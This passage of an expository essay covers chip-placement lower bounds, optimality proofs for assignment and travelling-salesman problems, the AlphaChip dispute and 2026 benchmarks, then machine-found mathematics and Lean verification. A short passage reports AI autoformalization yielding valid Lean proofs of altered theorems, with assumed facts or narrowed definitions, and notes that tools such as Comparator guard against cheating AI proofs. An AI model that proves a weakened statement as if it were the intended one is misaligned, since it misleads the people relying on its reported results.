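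Kahng and Reda change the nets instead. One of their methods adds a module to a net with at least three pins. Take the net from the earlier example, with pins at (2, 3), (7, 4) and (5, 9). A module at (4, 6) is already inside the net's rectangle, so adding it leaves the length at 11. In other layouts, the extra pin may make the net longer, but never shorter. After many such changes, the old layout still has the same total length. If the placer now produces a longer layout, it has failed to find one at least as short as its earlier result.

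Kahng and Reda tested four placers on modified IBM circuits with 10,000 to 210,000 components, and all four fell short to varying degrees. But the result applies to the modified netlist and is probably a poor guide to the gap on the original one. The test also can't show that a placer is good, because a placer that repeats its old layout may be repeating the same flaws.

### Lower bounds from easier problems

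Proving that a layout is close to optimal requires a lower bound, which is a cost that no valid layout can go below. The usual way to get one is to relax the problem by dropping some of its requirements. The relaxed problem still allows every valid layout, along with some invalid ones, so its lowest cost can't be higher than the lowest cost of a valid layout.

Suppose four modules have to fill a 2-by-2 square, and a 2-pin net joins each pair, making six nets. The shortest possible length for any one net is 1, so the total can't be below 6. Every arrangement has a total length of 8, because four pairs are side by side and two are diagonally opposite, at a distance of 2. All the layouts are therefore optimal, but the bound of 6 proves only that they are within a factor of 8/6, or about 1.33, of the optimum.

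A module in this square has only two direct neighbours, which gives a better bound. Each module connects to three others, so its nets have a total length of at least 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The sum over the four modules is 16, but this counts every net twice, so the total length is at least 8. The layouts have exactly this length, so they are optimal.

A similar argument works for timing. In the earlier example, before the placer moved the macro, the path needed a clock period of 1.23 nanoseconds, including 0.20 of wire delay. Without any wire delay, it would still need 1.03, so no placement with the same cells and no clock skew can run at a shorter period. If this is the slowest path on the chip, the layout's clock period is at most 1.23/1.03, or about 1.19, times the shortest possible. An engineer can do this calculation even for a huge chip, but it can't show whether the 0.20 nanoseconds of wire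 delay are avoidable.

Useful bounds on total wire length are harder to find. Kahng and Reda tried applying Donath's older method to modern placers and netlists, and it gave extremely large gaps. They suspect the bounds were far too low, in which case the layouts may have been much better than the gaps suggest.

Lower bounds are more developed for a simpler relative of placement, called the quadratic assignment problem. It assigns n facilities to n locations, where each pair of facilities has a "flow" between them, and the cost is

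the sum over all pairs of flow × distance

If the facilities are modules of equal size and the flow is the number of wires between them, this is a placement problem with only 2-pin nets. *QAPLIB*, maintained by Burkard, Çela and colleagues, collects test cases with the best known solutions and bounds. In the May 2018 version, the best known solution for Tai100a, a case with 100 facilities, has an objective value of 21,044,752, and the lower bound is 17,853,840. The solution's value is therefore at most 1.18 times the optimum. It may well be optimal, but the bound is too weak to prove it.

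### Solutions that researchers have proved optimal

In 1968 Nugent, Vollmann and Ruml posed a set of such problems, the largest with 30 facilities on a rectangular grid. Their best solution to the largest problem had an objective value of 3,093, where lower is better. Others reduced this to 3,064, and simulated annealing later found a solution with a value of 3,062. In 1992 a table of results still listed the optimum as "unknown".

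Anstreicher, Brixius and colleagues settled the question in *Solving large quadratic assignment problems on computational grids* (2002), using a method called branch and bound. It divides the possible assignments into groups and calculates a lower bound on the scores in each group. Suppose the best known assignment scores 100, where lower is better. If facility 1 goes in location 1, there are about 9 × 10³⁰ ways to place the rest. If the lower bound for this group is 104, the program can discard all of them at once. If the bound is 95, the program has to divide the group further, for example by the location of facility 2. Once the program has discarded or searched every group, it has proved that no assignment is better than the best one known.

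The computation ran from 8 to 15 June 2000 on about 650 machines at a time. A single workstation would have taken almost seven years. The program examined 11.9 billion groups and proved that the minimum cost was 6,124. This is equivalent to 3,062, because the newer figure counts each pair of facilities twice. Simulated annealing had therefore found an optimal solution at least eight years before anyone could prove it. This pattern is common. Drezner, Hahn and Taillard report in *Recent Advances for the Quadratic Assignment Problem with Special Emphasis on Instances* that most heuristics quickly come within a fraction of a percent of the best known cost for the usual test cases, but exact methods can't prove optimality once there are 30 to 40 facilities.

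Another of these problems came from electronics. In 1961 Leon Steinberg asked how to place 34 computer components on a 4-by-9 grid with the least wiring. *The Steinberg Wiring Problem* (2001) reports the first optimal solution for one way of measuring the distances between components.

Much larger problems can be easier if they have better lower bounds. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city and returns to the start. In *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) proved that a tour of length 142,382,641 was optimal for a problem called pla85900. The University of Waterloo traces a 7,397-city problem in the same series to work at AT&T Bell Laboratories on programmable logic arrays, a type of chip.

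Applegate and colleagues began with a relaxed problem in which every city has two links, but the links needn't form a single loop and the solution can include fractions of a link. They then added 18,312 conditions that every real tour satisfies, which excluded many solutions that weren't tours. The resulting lower bound was about 142,381,678, which is 0.0007% below the length of the tour. They used branch and bound to close the rest of the gap, showing that every remaining group of tours had a lower bound above 142,382,640. All distances are whole numbers, so no tour could be shorter than 142,382,641.

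For the 30-facility problem, the initial bound was 12.4% below the best solution, so the search had far more possible solutions to rule out. This explains how researchers could solve a problem with 85,900 cities when 30 facilities was close to the most they could handle.

Finding the optimal tour and proving it optimal took more than 136 years of computer time. The certificate is only 32.2 megabytes, and a separate program of 6,646 lines checked it in about 569 hours, which is still slow even though the bound was so tight. A heuristic had found the tour first, but as with signoff, the check doesn't depend on where the tour came from.

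### From small blocks to whole chips

Researchers have also found optimal placements for a few real circuit blocks. *An exact algorithm for wirelength optimal placements in VLSI design* (Funke, Hougardy and Schneider, 2016) presents an algorithm that places rectangles of different sizes with the least possible wire length. The algorithm gave the first optimal floorplans for three of the five problems in the widely studied MCNC set, and for an industrial design with 27 rectangles and thousands of nets. For larger designs, it could find layouts but not prove them optimal in a reasonable time. *Optimal Die Placement for Interposer-Based 3D ICs* (Osmolovskyi, Knechtel and colleagues, 2018) uses branch and bound for the related task of placing several chips on a shared base with the least wiring between them.

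By comparison, the Ariane processor has 133 macros and MemPool Group has 324, plus their standard cells. Exact methods have improved slowly for problems of this kind. *QUADS* (2026) reports that as of November 2026, 28 of the QAPLIB cases have no proven optimum, and the smallest of them has only 35 facilities. Difficulty doesn't depend only on size, since QAPLIB lists a proven optimum for a case with 128 facilities, but a chip netlist is thousands of times larger than either case.

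A chip's grid has a finite number of positions, so a complete search would eventually show whether a given netlist has a layout with less wire than the current one. In practice, nobody can finish such a search for a modern chip, and the known bounds are too weak to replace it, though a better bound could help with some chips. So even if a working chip's layout is already optimal, usually nobody can prove it.

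## How claims of better placement are tested: the AlphaChip dispute

Nobody can prove how close a real chip's layout is to the best one, so researchers test a placer by comparing its layouts with those from other placers or from people. The outcome depends on what they compare it with, which designs they use, how much computing time each placer gets and what they measure. Researchers have disagreed about all of these since Google published its results for AlphaChip in 2021.

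### The 2021 claim

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that their method takes less than six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics", including power, performance and area. They also wrote that no earlier automatic method had performed as well as people.

Their main evidence is a comparison, on five TPU blocks, of macro placements made by AlphaChip, by RePlAce and by people using a commercial tool. For each placement, software then placed the standard cells and estimated the routes, and the researchers measured the result before the detailed wiring. Each pair in this table gives AlphaChip's result first and the human result second. Slack is shown as the amount by which signals are late, so lower is better for every measure.

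| Block | Worst negative slack (ps) | Total negative slack (ns) | Wire length (m) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 / 136 | 23.3 / 47.6 | 51.29 / 51.12 | 3.59 / 3.74 |
| 2 | 59 / 75 | 170 / 98.1 | 59.11 / 62.92 | 3.13 / 3.56 |
| 3 | 11 / 18 | 2.2 / 0.2 | 20.80 / 20.74 | 1.38 / 1.42 |
| 4 | 52 / 58 | 0.7 / 17.9 | 28.50 / 29.16 | 2.21 / 2.17 |
| 5 | 68 / 107 | 141.0 / 97.2 | 36.59 / 37.99 | 3.28 / 3.23 |

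AlphaChip's worst slack was better than that of the human layouts on all five blocks, but its total negative slack was worse on blocks 2, 3 and 5. Its wires ranged from 6% shorter to 0.3% longer than the human ones. It used 12% less power on block 2 and was within about 4% on the others. These results fit the claim only if a total negative slack of 170 nanoseconds counts as comparable to 98.1, and the claim includes no limit on how much worse a result can be and still count as comparable.

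RePlAce's congestion exceeded the researchers' 1% limit on blocks 1 and 2, but it needed the least wire of the three methods on blocks 3, 4 and 5.

In 2024 Google DeepMind made the stronger claim that AlphaChip's layouts were "superhuman". It published a chart of their average reduction in wire length compared with the TPU design team's layouts, but wire length is only one of the measures in the original claim.

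### The critics' case

Critics argue that Google compared AlphaChip with weak competition. Markov objects in *The False Dawn* (2023) that Google didn't describe the human designers' qualifications or effort. A team that stops as soon as its layout is good enough is easier to beat than one that keeps improving it. Markov is a placement researcher at Synopsys, which sells competing software.

According to Markov, Google's tests also put the competing software at a disadvantage. RePlAce was designed for full netlists with millions of small components, but Google gave it a netlist with the standard cells already grouped into clusters. Google also compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing but didn't report the timing, power or wire length of annealing's finished layouts.

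Markov also considers the six-hour figure misleading because it leaves out 48 hours of earlier training on 20 other blocks. That training adds about 10 hours per block when spread over the five test blocks. AlphaChip would still be much faster than people who need months, but slower than software that finishes in minutes.

Critics also say that AlphaChip places macros on too coarse a grid. On ibm10, a public IBM circuit, Google's method produced a layout with 60% more wire than RePlAce's. The circuit has many small macros, and the grid forced them apart. The IBM circuits are more crowded than Google's blocks and have macros of more varied sizes, so the gap on Google's blocks may be smaller.

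Outsiders can't repeat the original comparison without the five TPU blocks, which Google keeps confidential. Google did release code called Circuit Training, but Kahng pointed out in 2023 slides that it differs from the published method. In the proxy cost, the code gives density a weight of 1.0 and congestion a weight of 0.5, instead of the paper's 0.01 for each. The code also expects the netlist's components to have approximate starting positions, which the paper doesn't mention. In Kahng's figures, poor starting positions made the final wires 7% longer.

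Patrick Madden of Binghamton University has compared the wire lengths that various placers achieve on 18 chips. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* gives the averages as multiples of RePlAce's: 1.01 and 1.04 for two versions of the academic placer NTUplace, 1.17 for simulated annealing and 1.35 for Google's method. The results for Google's method came from Cheng and Kahng's group, which had spent about a year working with the released code. Madden didn't run the method independently, so the comparison shares any faults in the group's tests. The magazine asked Google for its own benchmark results but didn't receive any.

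### Google's reply

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) respond mainly to the first study by Cheng and colleagues (2023), in which annealing and a commercial placer did better than AlphaChip. They argue that the study didn't test their method as published.

"That Chip Has Sailed", the AlphaChip team's 2024 reply to its critics, mainly objects that "Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement" tested the method without pre-training, in which the network practises on other blocks before it places the one in question. The reply compares this to judging a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. In an earlier test on the Ariane processor, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to come close to what a pre-trained one produced in 6.

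Goldie and colleagues also say the study used too little computing power. During training, programs called collectors use the current network to make practice placements and record the results. The study used 26 collectors and 8 graphics processors, while Google had used 512 collectors and 16 graphics processors. The study published training curves for four of its six test cases, and Goldie and colleagues concluded from them that training was incomplete in all four.

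The last major objection is that the test chips used 45- and 12-nanometre technology, while Google's blocks used technology below 7 nanometres. Below about 10 nanometres, a factory usually has to print a layer in several steps, so congestion becomes a problem at lower densities. The proxy cost may therefore need different weights for older chips than for Google's.

Goldie and colleagues reply that the code used the starting positions only to even out the sizes of the standard-cell clusters. When they left out this step on one TPU block, the wires were 0.8% shorter and the timing hardly changed. A reader of the magazine article objected that this was a single new block with plenty of empty space, where even a poor placer might do well.

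Google's best evidence that AlphaChip beats commercial placers is a blind test from May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible for it ranked anonymous placements by their final measurements, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1 with 4 ties. It also produced the best placement more often than human experts did. If two placers were equally good, a score at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 would occur about once in 20 tests, and 15 to 1 about once in 1,900, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But Google has not published the layouts or measurements, and Goldie and colleagues say that the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons. The commercial placers may also have improved since 2020.

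Each side accuses the other of withholding data. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the synthesized netlists behind the 2023 study's 45-nanometre results and did not receive them. Cheng and colleagues have since published the code, scripts and data for their newer study.

*Nature*, which published the 2021 paper, put it through a second peer review. In 2024 the journal published an addendum instead of a correction, giving more detail about the method. That outcome supports the paper's integrity, but peer review doesn't show which placer makes better layouts.

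### What production use shows

Google also points out that it uses AlphaChip's layouts in its own chips. Goldie and colleagues count 10 in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the third, plus 7 in the Axion processors. Working chips are good evidence that AlphaChip can produce correct layouts, but much weaker evidence that its layouts are better than others.

Suppose two placements of a block both meet timing at the required clock speed, but one has 10% more wire. Either could go into a working chip. The extra wire would waste some power, but someone could notice this only by comparing the chip with one that nobody built.

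Goldie and colleagues reply that Google wouldn't accept inferior layouts in a multi-billion-dollar project just to support a research paper. This is a good reason to think the layouts weren't much worse than those Google's engineers would otherwise have used. But an engineer might reasonably choose a slightly worse layout if it is ready weeks earlier. The argument also doesn't apply to placers that Google never tried, and the published counts leave out the AlphaChip layouts that engineers turned down.

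### The updated assessment

Cheng and colleagues designed their 2025 study to address Google's objections. It went through two rounds of peer review, whereas the first study was an invited conference paper that had not been peer reviewed.

| | Google's set-up | 2023 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 blocks | None | Google's released network, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
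| Collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training iterations | 200 suggested with the code | 200 | Up to 400 |
| Technology | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

Having fewer collectors shouldn't matter much, because Google researchers had written that more of them speed up training without changing the final quality. They had also recommended a set-up with 8 graphics processors. As a test, Cheng and colleagues ran AlphaChip on the 7-nanometre version of Ariane that Google had released. They got a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 from Google's own run, so they were probably using the software correctly.

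They tested three designs in all three technologies, for a total of nine cases. Besides Ariane and MemPool Group, they used BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros. The placers were AlphaChip, simulated annealing, RePlAce and Cadence's commercial macro placer. Experts from IBM Research, ETH Zurich and the University of California, San Diego, contributed human layouts. The same Cadence tools then completed every layout, so that differences in the results would come from the macro positions.

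The design-rule check didn't show any placer to be better than another. All the routed layouts passed it except those of MemPool Group at 7 nanometres. Every placer's layout of that design had spacing violations, fewer than 200 in each, because an error in the test files left a blockage layer covering a few of the macros' pins.

Every layout missed its timing target, including the human ones. Engineers would have had to slow the clock or make more repairs before signoff. The layouts can still be compared by how far they missed the target. These are the results for BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, where the target was a clock period of 1.3 nanoseconds:

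| Placer | Wire length (m) | Worst slack (ps) | Shortest clock period (ns) | Proxy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 | −230 | 1.530 | 0.970 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | −230 | 1.530 | 0.878 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | −191 | 1.491 | 1.151 |
| Cadence | 23.1 | −144 | 1.444 | 1.024 |
| Human | 25.9 | −97 | 1.397 | 1.263 |

The slowest signal in the human layout is 97 picoseconds late, so the layout needs a clock period of about 1.300 + 0.097 = 1.397 nanoseconds, or 716 megahertz. AlphaChip's layout needs 1.300 + 0.230 = 1.530 nanoseconds, or 654 megahertz. Without further repairs, the human layout could run about 9% faster, and it has 22% less wire. Cheng and colleagues judged the human layouts better than AlphaChip's in five of the six cases with the two larger designs.

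Cadence's placer used the least wire in eight of the nine cases and was within 2% of the best in the other. The largest gap was on BlackParrot at 12 nanometres, where Cadence's placer used 34% less wire than AlphaChip. But AlphaChip's layout had better timing there. Its worst signal was late by 5.9% of the clock period, compared with 8.7% for Cadence's.

Some other results favour AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues report that it had better total negative slack than annealing in six of nine cases, although their results table appears to show five. On Ariane at 45 nanometres, AlphaChip's worst slack equalled the human layout's, at −88 picoseconds. The starting positions that Kahng had criticized made little difference on Ariane at 7 nanometres, which supports Google's reply.

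The value of pre-training depended on the design. On Ariane, a network without pre-training reached a good layout about as quickly as a pre-trained one. On a 532-macro design made of four copies of Ariane, training failed without pre-training but succeeded with Google's pre-trained network. This size is relevant because, according to the *Nature* addendum, Google has used AlphaChip on blocks with over 500 macros. AlphaChip took 189 hours on this design. Annealing took 10 hours on far less hardware, and its layout had 12% less wire by the half-perimeter estimate. But annealing's results worsened more with size than AlphaChip's. Its wire length for the four copies was 6.4% more than four times its wire length for one copy, compared with 3.7% more for AlphaChip.

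The updated assessment is good evidence that AlphaChip isn't the best placer for public designs and that it doesn't match experts on large ones. The assessment can't show whether AlphaChip beat Google's designers on the five original blocks. The 7-nanometre technology is an academic model, not a factory's real process. Cheng and colleagues also tested the method as published in 2021, without the newer tool that Google now recommends for placing standard-cell clusters. Cheng and Kahng have an interest in the outcome because they helped develop RePlAce, though RePlAce wasn't the overall winner.

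### Why one measurement isn't enough

In the BlackParrot table, the human layout has the worst proxy cost and the best timing. Cheng and colleagues tested how closely proxy cost tracks the final measures on 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane at 7 nanometres, using Kendall's rank correlation. For a given measure, the correlation is 1 if the layout with the lower proxy cost did better in every pair of layouts, 0 if it did better in half of them and −1 if it did better in none.

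Proxy cost had a correlation of 0.40 with wire length, 0.32 with power and 0.05 with worst slack, so the layout with the lower proxy cost had the better worst slack in only about 53% of pairs. With 30 layouts, chance alone can easily shift the correlation by 0.13, so the true correlation with worst slack could be somewhat higher, or zero.

All 30 layouts had proxy costs below 1.0. Goldie and colleagues object to a similar cutoff in the 2023 study, and the objection has some merit, because a sample that included bad layouts would probably show a stronger connection. But a placer also has to choose among good layouts, where the proxy cost barely predicts timing. Goldie and colleagues add that language models also train on a noisy target, predicting the next word, and still become useful. This comparison shows that an imperfect target can work, but it isn't evidence that the proxy cost does.

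One remedy is to keep several layouts and measure them all later. *DiversePlace* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a placer to find layouts with similarly short wires but different macro positions. In its tests, the layout with the shortest wires wasn't always the least congested.

The results also vary from run to run. Cheng and colleagues ran AlphaChip on Ariane at 7 nanometres without pre-training, three times with each of three seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices). The proxy cost varied little, from 0.934 to 0.965, but total negative slack ranged from −59.9 to −355.0 nanoseconds. Even with the same seed on the same machine, training could succeed once and fail the next time.

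Simulated annealing always gives the same layout for a given seed. Across ten seeds, its total negative slack ranged from −37.3 to −141.1 nanoseconds and averaged −93.7, compared with AlphaChip's average of −160.0. Someone who ran each placer only once might still have concluded that AlphaChip was better, because it had the better result in 19 of the 90 possible pairings of one AlphaChip run with one annealing run.

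Other steps add noise. Before macro placement, a program groups the standard cells into clusters, partly at random. Cheng and colleagues made five groupings of the same netlist and ran annealing on each. Four of the layouts had worst slacks between −95 and −104 picoseconds, and the fifth had −398.

This variation makes small differences hard to interpret. In Google's 2021 comparison, AlphaChip's lead over people in worst slack was between 6 and 52 picoseconds. In the nine runs on Ariane, the standard deviation of the worst slack was about 30 picoseconds. Ariane is a different chip, so the noise on Google's blocks may have been smaller. AlphaChip also led on all five blocks, which would happen one time in 32 if AlphaChip and people were equally likely to lead on each block. But Markov is right that Google should have tested whether the differences were larger than the noise.

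### Tests from 2026

More recent comparisons involve new kinds of placers and more final measurements, but they have some of the same weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning*, from November 2026, scores floorplans of the L-shaped industrial design by combining four components, each between 0 and 1:

score = 100 × congestion^0.35 × timing^0.50 × wire length^0.10 × utilization^0.05

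Because the formula multiplies the components, a good wire length can't make up for terrible congestion. A layout with 0.1 for congestion and perfect values for everything else would score only 45.

The engineer's earlier floorplan scored 91.88. The Nova-Silicon team's specialized system, Nova-SI, averaged 57.97 over eight floorplans, and the best general-purpose agent, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 31.17 over four. Nova-SI kept an average lead of at least 22 points when the team tried 2,187 other combinations of the scales behind the components.

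However, the team built Nova-SI, wrote the scoring formula and had this design available during development. A system can do worse on a new design than on a familiar one. The measurements stop before the clock tree and detailed wiring, and the design is private. The time the engineer spent on the human floorplan is unknown. The study is therefore stronger evidence that machines haven't caught up with people on this block than that Nova-SI is generally better than other systems.

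Agents that could only read and edit files produced 12 floorplans, 9 of which were illegal because macros overlapped or crossed the boundary. A program can confirm this from the coordinates, regardless of how the score is weighted.

In *PlaceReasoner-Beta*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an open alternative, *PlaceReasoner-Bench*, from eight public designs, each in a square and an elongated version. They scored the layouts after full routing with open-source tools. They note that about half the circuits in an earlier open benchmark contain no macros. Among the methods whose layouts passed the design-rule check, their own placer had the best timing on all the square versions. It was also the only method that routed all eight elongated versions with no more than two violations each. So a poor placement can prevent the router from finishing a layout cleanly, although this didn't happen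 in Cheng and colleagues' tests. Google's objection to old test chips also applies to this benchmark, which uses 45-nanometre technology, and the winning placer again comes from the people who made the test.

An open contest avoids that last problem. The company Partcl and the trading firm Hudson River Trading ran a public macro placement challenge in 2026. Under the rules in Partcl's *macro place challenge 2026* (2026), entrants first compete on proxy cost. The organizers then run the top seven entries through a full layout flow on 45-nanometre designs, including one or two that the entrants haven't seen, and measure timing and area. The $20,000 grand prize depends on this second stage. An entry doesn't qualify if its timing on any design is worse than both annealing's and RePlAce's.

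In *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*, naveenvenkat reports that the team came first on proxy cost, with an average of 0.9507 over 17 IBM designs. The team's placer used repeated search and repair. In one part of the work, it tried about 11.7 million changes and kept 2% of them. Some layouts that looked legal in the team's own calculations had overlapping macros once the official scorer rounded the positions, so the team added small gaps. The write-up doesn't include the timing results from the second stage, and a low proxy cost does little to predict them.

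### Data that would settle the claim

To find out whether AlphaChip beat Google's designers in 2021, other researchers would need the five netlists, or altered versions that hide Google's trade secrets. They would also need the three placements of each block and a record of how long the designers worked on theirs. If the licences allow it, Google could also release the measurements from its blind test, with the names of the commercial placers removed.

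Whether AlphaChip is better than today's other placers is a separate question that needs a new test. Google and the makers of rival placers could each choose the settings for their own software, and a neutral group could run all of it on designs that none of them had seen. They would have to agree in advance on the measures, a computing budget and the number of hours given to human designers. Licences needn't prevent such a test, since Cadence gave Cheng and colleagues permission to publish the scripts for its tools. Suitable designs are harder to find. Goldie and colleagues know of no open benchmarks for the most advanced processes, and companies keep their own designs secret.

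The neutral group would also have to run each placer many times. On Ariane, AlphaChip's average total negative slack differed from annealing's by 66 nanoseconds. Given the variation that Cheng and colleagues found between runs, about eight runs of each placer would be just enough to detect that difference, if a difference must be twice its standard error. Detecting a true difference of 20 nanoseconds would take nearly 90 runs of each. At about 36 hours per run, AlphaChip's runs alone would occupy one training server for more than four months for this one design, and a better rival could appear before the test ended.

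A company with a single block to lay out can run several placers on its own netlist, route every layout and choose by the final measurements, without knowing which placer is better in general. For BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, it would have chosen the human layout for speed or Cadence's for low power.

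## Machine-made designs in other fields, compared by what can be checked

A company with two layouts of a block can measure which is better, but it usually can't tell how much better a third might be. Machines also produce mathematical proofs, algorithms, antennas and drugs, often without usable reasons. Three questions help to compare them with chip layouts:

- Is there a complete reference, meaning a statement of everything the design has to do?
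- Is there a sound and affordable check that the design meets the reference?
- Is there a bound on how much better another design could be?

The netlist, the timing constraints and the factory's rules give a nearly complete reference for checking the placer's part of the work. Signoff is practical and mostly sound, but useful bounds on a layout's quality exist only for small blocks. Compiled code is similar, since a validator like the one in CompCert can confirm that a translation preserves the program's behavior but not that it is the fastest possible.

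### A counterexample in three lines

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²), and subtracting x² from the second number undoes it. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures, roughly, how much the map stretches space near each point, and for this example it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then some polynomial map undoes it.

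In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three variables. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that Alpöge found it with the language model Fable 5. The map turns (x, y, z) into (u, v, w), where

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). No map can undo that, because it would have to return three different answers for one input. Anyone can check the second point by hand. There xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and

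u = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

v = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Expanding the determinant takes longer by hand, but algebra software does it routinely. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle.

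Finding the map is much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which must cancel. Three polynomials of degree seven have at most 360 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed.

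The formula for the counterexample came without an explanation, but it was valid without one. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, found simple properties that account for which combinations of variables appear in it, but not for the coefficients. Tao's post gives a geometric explanation that starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic, which usually splits into three linear factors. Any of the three could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same cubic. But if the inputs change only slightly, the factors stay far enough apart to tell which is which, so the multiplication can be undone locally. Tao must then show that a suitable set of these inputs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He proves this by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

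A counterexample either refutes the conjecture or doesn't, so the question about bounds doesn't apply here. Mathematicians can still look for a simpler counterexample, or for one with two variables, a case that was open when Tao wrote.

### A proof with hundreds of thousands of lines

In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous map between them has a continuous inverse. They are smoothly equivalent if some such map and its inverse are also smooth. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) uses y = x³ to show the difference. This function is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical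 tangent at zero and so isn't smooth there.

A reader can check the Jacobian counterexample with a few sums, but can't check an exotic sphere that way. Finding one map to the ordinary sphere that isn't smooth is not enough, because another map might be. The proof has to rule out every possible map at once, by showing that the two spaces differ in some quantity that would be equal if they were smoothly equivalent.

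OpenAI wrote its claimed disproof of the smooth 4D Poincaré conjecture in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, tests whether each step follows from the definitions and axioms. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) counted 327,902 lines in the accompanying Lean files. The kernel can check the proof without anyone reading them all. GeekRadar reports that Lean accepted the proof with only its standard axioms and no skipped steps.

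The theorem proved in Lean states that at least one exotic sphere exists. It doesn't cover further results in the six papers released with it, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres. The papers also contain a second proof of the main result, based on a tool called Khovanov homology, but that proof has no Lean version yet. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Kim Morrison, who helped develop the mathematics behind the second proof, invites others to help write one. The conjecture is false even without that Lean version, since one proof is enough.

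### Does the formal statement mean what people intended?

Lean can show that a statement has been proved, but "not whether it is the intended statement" (*Validating a Lean Proof*, The Lean Language Reference). For example, someone might want to state that subtracting 1 from a number always makes it smaller. If they write this for Lean's natural numbers, it is false, because Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. A proof that it is false would be correct but would tell us nothing about ordinary subtraction.

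Formal statements often fail to match the intended mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements that Google DeepMind maintains in Lean. Its contributors have fixed 291 statements that didn't match the intended mathematics. When they audited a sample of 100, they found 14 that were unfaithful to some degree. Seven had small changes of meaning that left a problem at least as hard as the original, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Sometimes the original source was at fault. Attempts to formalize Paul Erdős's problem 978 showed that the published question lacked several necessary conditions.

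AI systems make these mistakes too. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes valid Lean proofs of theorems that no longer matched the ones in the literature. Some theorems assumed facts that should have been proved, and others used definitions that left out cases the theorem should have covered.

One precaution is to write the statement before anyone has a proof, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the proof. The Jacobian conjecture was already in Google DeepMind's collection when Alpöge announced the counterexample, and a Lean proof confirmed the result against that version. A tool called Comparator uses the same precaution against cheating. A trusted person writes a file containing only the statement, and the tool checks that the submitted proof has exactly the same statement, including every definition it depends on. In its strictest mode, it also runs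 several independently written kernels. The Lean Language Reference recommends this for unreviewed AI-generated proofs, which it treats as potentially malicious.

A person still has to read the statement, but that is far less work than reading the proof. The Poincaré statement is short and adapts one from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A chip company has a harder job, because its RTL may run to many thousands of lines.

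### Matrix multiplication and the fewest possible products

Algorithms for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, are as easy to check as the Jacobian counterexample, and they also have a measure of quality. Take a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), and another with rows (e, f) and (g, h). The rows of their product are (ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh), so the usual method needs eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

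| Product | Formula |
|---|---|
| p₁ | (a + d)(e + h) |
| p₂ | (c + d)e |
| p₃ | a(f − h) |
| p₄ | d(g − e) |
| p₅ | (a + b)h |
| p₆ | (c − a)(e + f) |
| p₇ | (b − d)(g + h) |

The four entries of the answer are p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇, p₃ + p₅, p₂ + p₄ and p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆. To check the second entry, expand p₃ + p₅:

af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh

The other three entries work out in the same way. Expanding all four proves that the scheme is right for all numbers, even though it looks arbitrary. The letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix, so the same scheme can multiply the blocks and save multiplications at every level. The number of multiplications for two n-by-n matrices then grows roughly as n^2.807 instead of n^3.

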